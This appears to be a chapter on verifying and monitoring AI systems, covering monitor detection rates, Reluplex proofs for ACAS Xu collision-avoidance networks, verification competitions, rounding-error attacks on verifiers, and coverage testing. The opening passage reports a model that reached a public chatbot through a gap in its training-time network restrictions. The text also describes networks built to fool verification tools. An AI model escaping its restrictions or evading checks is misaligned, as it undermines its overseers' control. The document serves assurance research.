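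The multiplication is valid only if the monitor detects the remaining failures as well as it detects those used to test it. Testers usually measure a monitor on failures they know how to produce, but the remaining ones may be rare because they are unusual, and therefore harder to recognise. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared failures for a similar reason. The safety case needs evidence of how well the monitor detects unfamiliar failures, which a high average detection rate does not provide.

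A monitor must also trigger a response in time to prevent harm. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet during training, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours. Anyone who counts this as a successful detection would also have to show that the model could have done no serious harm before the run stopped.

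## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A mathematical proof can show that a network has a stated property for every input in a range, including inputs that no tester would try. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and current tools can prove or disprove each property in under two minutes. Language models are millions of times larger, and much of what people want from them is hard to state mathematically.

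### A table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

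Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table, one for each of the 45 combinations of five values for the previous advice and nine for the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. It gives every advisory a score, with the lowest score indicating the best advisory. All 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

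Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. Testing therefore can't cover every case, as it can for one step of the Game of Life, where a cell and its neighbors have only 512 possible patterns.

Katz and colleagues set out to prove, for example, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying almost straight towards the aircraft, and both are flying fast.

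### A complete proof for two units

A network with one input x and two ReLU units shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Unit A computes ReLU(x), unit B computes ReLU(x − 1), and the output is

y = A − 2B

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 3. Each unit is either off, returning zero, or on, returning its sum unchanged. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is a linear function.

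| Unit A | Unit B | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | 2 − x | 1 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last pattern is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. In each of the others, the output follows a straight line, so its largest value is at one end of the interval. Checking the ends therefore proves the property for every x from −1 to 3. With five inputs, each pattern covers a region with flat sides instead of an interval, and linear programming, a standard method, finds the largest output there.

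The same analysis can disprove a property, such as the claim that y always stays below 0.5. Tests at −1, 0, 2 and 3 all pass, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and −1, but the second row of the table shows that any x from 0.5 to 1 breaks the claim. Each such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

### Excluding patterns in groups

A network with 300 units has 2^300 possible on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, too many to check one at a time. The solution is to rule out many patterns together. In the small network, if B is off, then x is at most 1, so A is at most 1, and y is at most 1 whether A is on or off. This covers two patterns in one step. If B is on, then x is at least 1, so A must be on too, and y = 2 − x is again at most 1.

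Reluplex, written by Katz and colleagues, also tries to avoid choosing whether each unit is on or off. It treats the sum entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate quantities, which may be temporarily inconsistent. To look for an output of at least 0.5 in the small network, it could start with everything at zero and raise y to 0.5. To satisfy the equations, it can then set A's output to 0.5, which requires a sum of 0.5 and therefore x = 0.5. B's sum is then −0.5, so B returns zero. All the values are now consistent, so the program has found a counterexample without trying any on/off patterns.

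If five such repairs to the same unit fail, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit on and one with it off. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the rest. For the property about an approaching intruder, the longest chain of splits averaged 22. A contradiction after 22 splits excludes all 2^278 on-off patterns that share those 22 settings.

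There is no guarantee that this will work quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They showed that a ReLU network can represent a well-known puzzle in this family, called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can check this condition by computing

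1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

Each condition's result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so the results for n conditions add up to n only if all of them hold. A program that could always quickly determine whether a network's output can reach n could therefore also quickly determine whether all n conditions can hold at once. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

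### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most of the 45. The times in the table are totals for the checks that finished.

| Situation | Required advice | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
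| Intruder ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | |
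| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for 1 | 11 |
| Nearby intruder, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| Far-away intruder, previous advice strong left | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The counterexample for large vertical separation was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, so it revealed a real fault. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Earlier proofs would not apply to the retrained network.

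Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the advice. For one input, they proved that changing each of the five numbers by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but when they allowed changes of up to 0.05, they found one that did. Proving robustness for another input, with changes of up to 0.1, took four hours.

### The state of the art in 2026

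Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) covers 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The 186 questions include the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not finish.

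The best tools combine splitting with straight-line bounds, which graphics processors can calculate quickly. In the two-unit network, simple ranges put A between 0 and 3 and B between 0 and 2, so all they show is that y is at most 3. But for x between −1 and 3, A is never above 0.75x + 0.75, and B is never below 0.375(x − 1). Substituting these lines gives

y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − 0.75(x − 1) = 1.5

This is much closer to the true maximum of 1, although the proof still needs a split on B. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits.

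The table shows the best results on some of the other networks. "Settled" means a tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
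| Larger image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |

The image generators show that the difficulty of a proof does not depend on the number of weights alone. Splitting input ranges into small pieces is practical for five inputs but not for thousands of pixels. The largest network in the competition, a photograph classifier, has 138 million weights. Its properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

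Most properties of image classifiers concern local robustness, for example that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label. In other benchmarks, the property is that an output stays within limits or that it rises when an input rises.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that classifies 57% of images correctly, compared with about 94% for Jordan's ordinary networks. A tool could prove for only 35% of images that the network stays correct when pixels change by up to 8/255. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 questions remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

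### The distance to language models

Language models are transformers, and one benchmark in the competition consists of two small transformers that classify images. They have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, while the largest K2-Horizon model has about five million times as many weights. Their designers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Some of the road-image generators contain transformers too, but those generators have only five inputs.

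Another benchmark deals directly with language, and its network must recognise when people ask a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights takes 30 of those numbers as input. The researchers generated different wordings of a question, converted them in the same way, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The tools then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

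A proof of this kind covers infinitely many points, but only for the small classifier. It does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording may produce numbers outside the box. It also does not show that the chatbot will answer the question honestly. A proof about a conversation would have to cover many successive runs of the language model as well, one for each token.

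### Errors in the tools and in rounding

Verification programs can contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported results from one tool, 94 from another and one from the winning tool. A late bug in how the first tool reported counterexamples caused most of the 955. Two benchmarks include questions with known answers or hidden counterexamples to expose such errors. For most questions, however, a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The competition's organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

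This matters more as the tools become more complex. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, which is encouraging but does not prove it correct.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers make small rounding errors, like those that made the training runs of Feng and colleagues diverge from one another. A malicious developer could exploit this difference to build a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly on a real computer.

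Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic. These networks misled every verification tool tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector by accident, but a tiny rounding error could still break a property that holds with no margin. Proving a slightly stricter property helps if one can also bound the total rounding error in the running code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines the more direct approach of applying software verification tools to the code itself, but notes that earlier attempts had mixed results.

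Reluplex had a related weakness because its own calculations used rounded arithmetic. It regularly checked the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

### From the network to the aircraft

Proving a property of a network's advice may not be enough to keep an aircraft safe. In the property about an approaching intruder, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network will not indicate that all is clear when a collision is imminent, but it does not show that the network warns early enough to prevent one.

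Proving that the aircraft avoids collisions would require a model of how it responds to advice, how the intruder moves, and how accurate the sensors are. Katz and colleagues left this for future work. One benchmark in the 2026 competition includes such a model for simple control tasks, and the best tools settled all 12 of its questions. But these systems have only two to six changing quantities, such as position and speed, and a proof holds for a real machine only if the model describes that machine accurately.

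People can also choose the wrong property to verify. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst advice when the intruder was distant and much slower, but 35 of 36 networks broke this rule. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The counterexamples had exposed a mistake in the specification, not the networks. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because the tool reports success.

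### Proof-based guarantees for advanced AI

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want developers of advanced AI to prove that their systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. Supporters argue that testing cannot rule out rare disasters, and that an AI could search for the proof because a much simpler program can check it.

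Sifakis is sceptical because people now want AI systems to be responsible or aligned with human values, and these properties are hard to define formally. He accepts that some goals can be defined formally, such as avoiding collisions between cars. But even if every car meets its own goals, the cars together may cause traffic jams, so someone has to specify the behaviour of the whole system too.

His objection is strong for properties such as honesty, which depend on what words mean and what the listener already knows, but weaker for limits on what an AI can do. A rule that an agent may never write outside one folder is easy to state exactly, and the proof can be about the conventional program that enforces it, not the model. Enforcing such a rule could prevent some kinds of damage even if the model behaved badly, though it would not make the agent honest or its work useful.

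### Coverage as a middle course

When testers can't prove a system correct, they can at least check that their tests exercise every part of it. The aviation guidance DO-178B requires this for the most critical software, using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program raises an alarm if p and q are both true. The tests must show that changing either p or q alone can change the result. Three tests are enough: both true, only p true, and only q true. For a decision with many conditions, this takes far fewer tests than trying every combination.

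Neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests activate, adapts the idea to networks. Marijan and Gotlieb trace it to the testing system DeepXplore. In the two-unit network, one input, x = 2, activates both units, so coverage is 100%. But the output y is 0 for that input, so the test does not disprove the false claim that y stays below 0.5.

Covering every possible pattern of units is much more demanding, but it can still miss a fault. In the small network, the inputs −0.5, 0.25 and 2 cover all three possible patterns and give outputs of 0, 0.25 and 0. These outputs don't disprove the claim either. The coverage test tries only one point in each region, so it can miss a fault at the extremes, which a proof would check.

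Full coverage does not make larger networks reliable either. DeepXplore detects errors by comparing several networks, so it misses any error they all make, however high the coverage. Sun, Huang and Kroening used the aviation rule to develop four stricter criteria for testing how units in one layer affect units in the next, but the number of combinations to cover grows very quickly with network size.

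*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains why coverage works better for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Inputs that follow the same path through a program tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can represent many. Networks have no obvious paths of this kind, so Li and colleagues use the values in a network's last hidden layer to choose a small set of test inputs that represents the conditions of use.

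Their method needed only about half as many labelled inputs as simple random sampling to estimate accuracy with the same precision. The saving is worthwhile when a label requires a biopsy, for example. However, the method still produces an estimate rather than a proof, and halving the number of tests would still leave the billions of hours of testing needed for aircraft software far out of reach.
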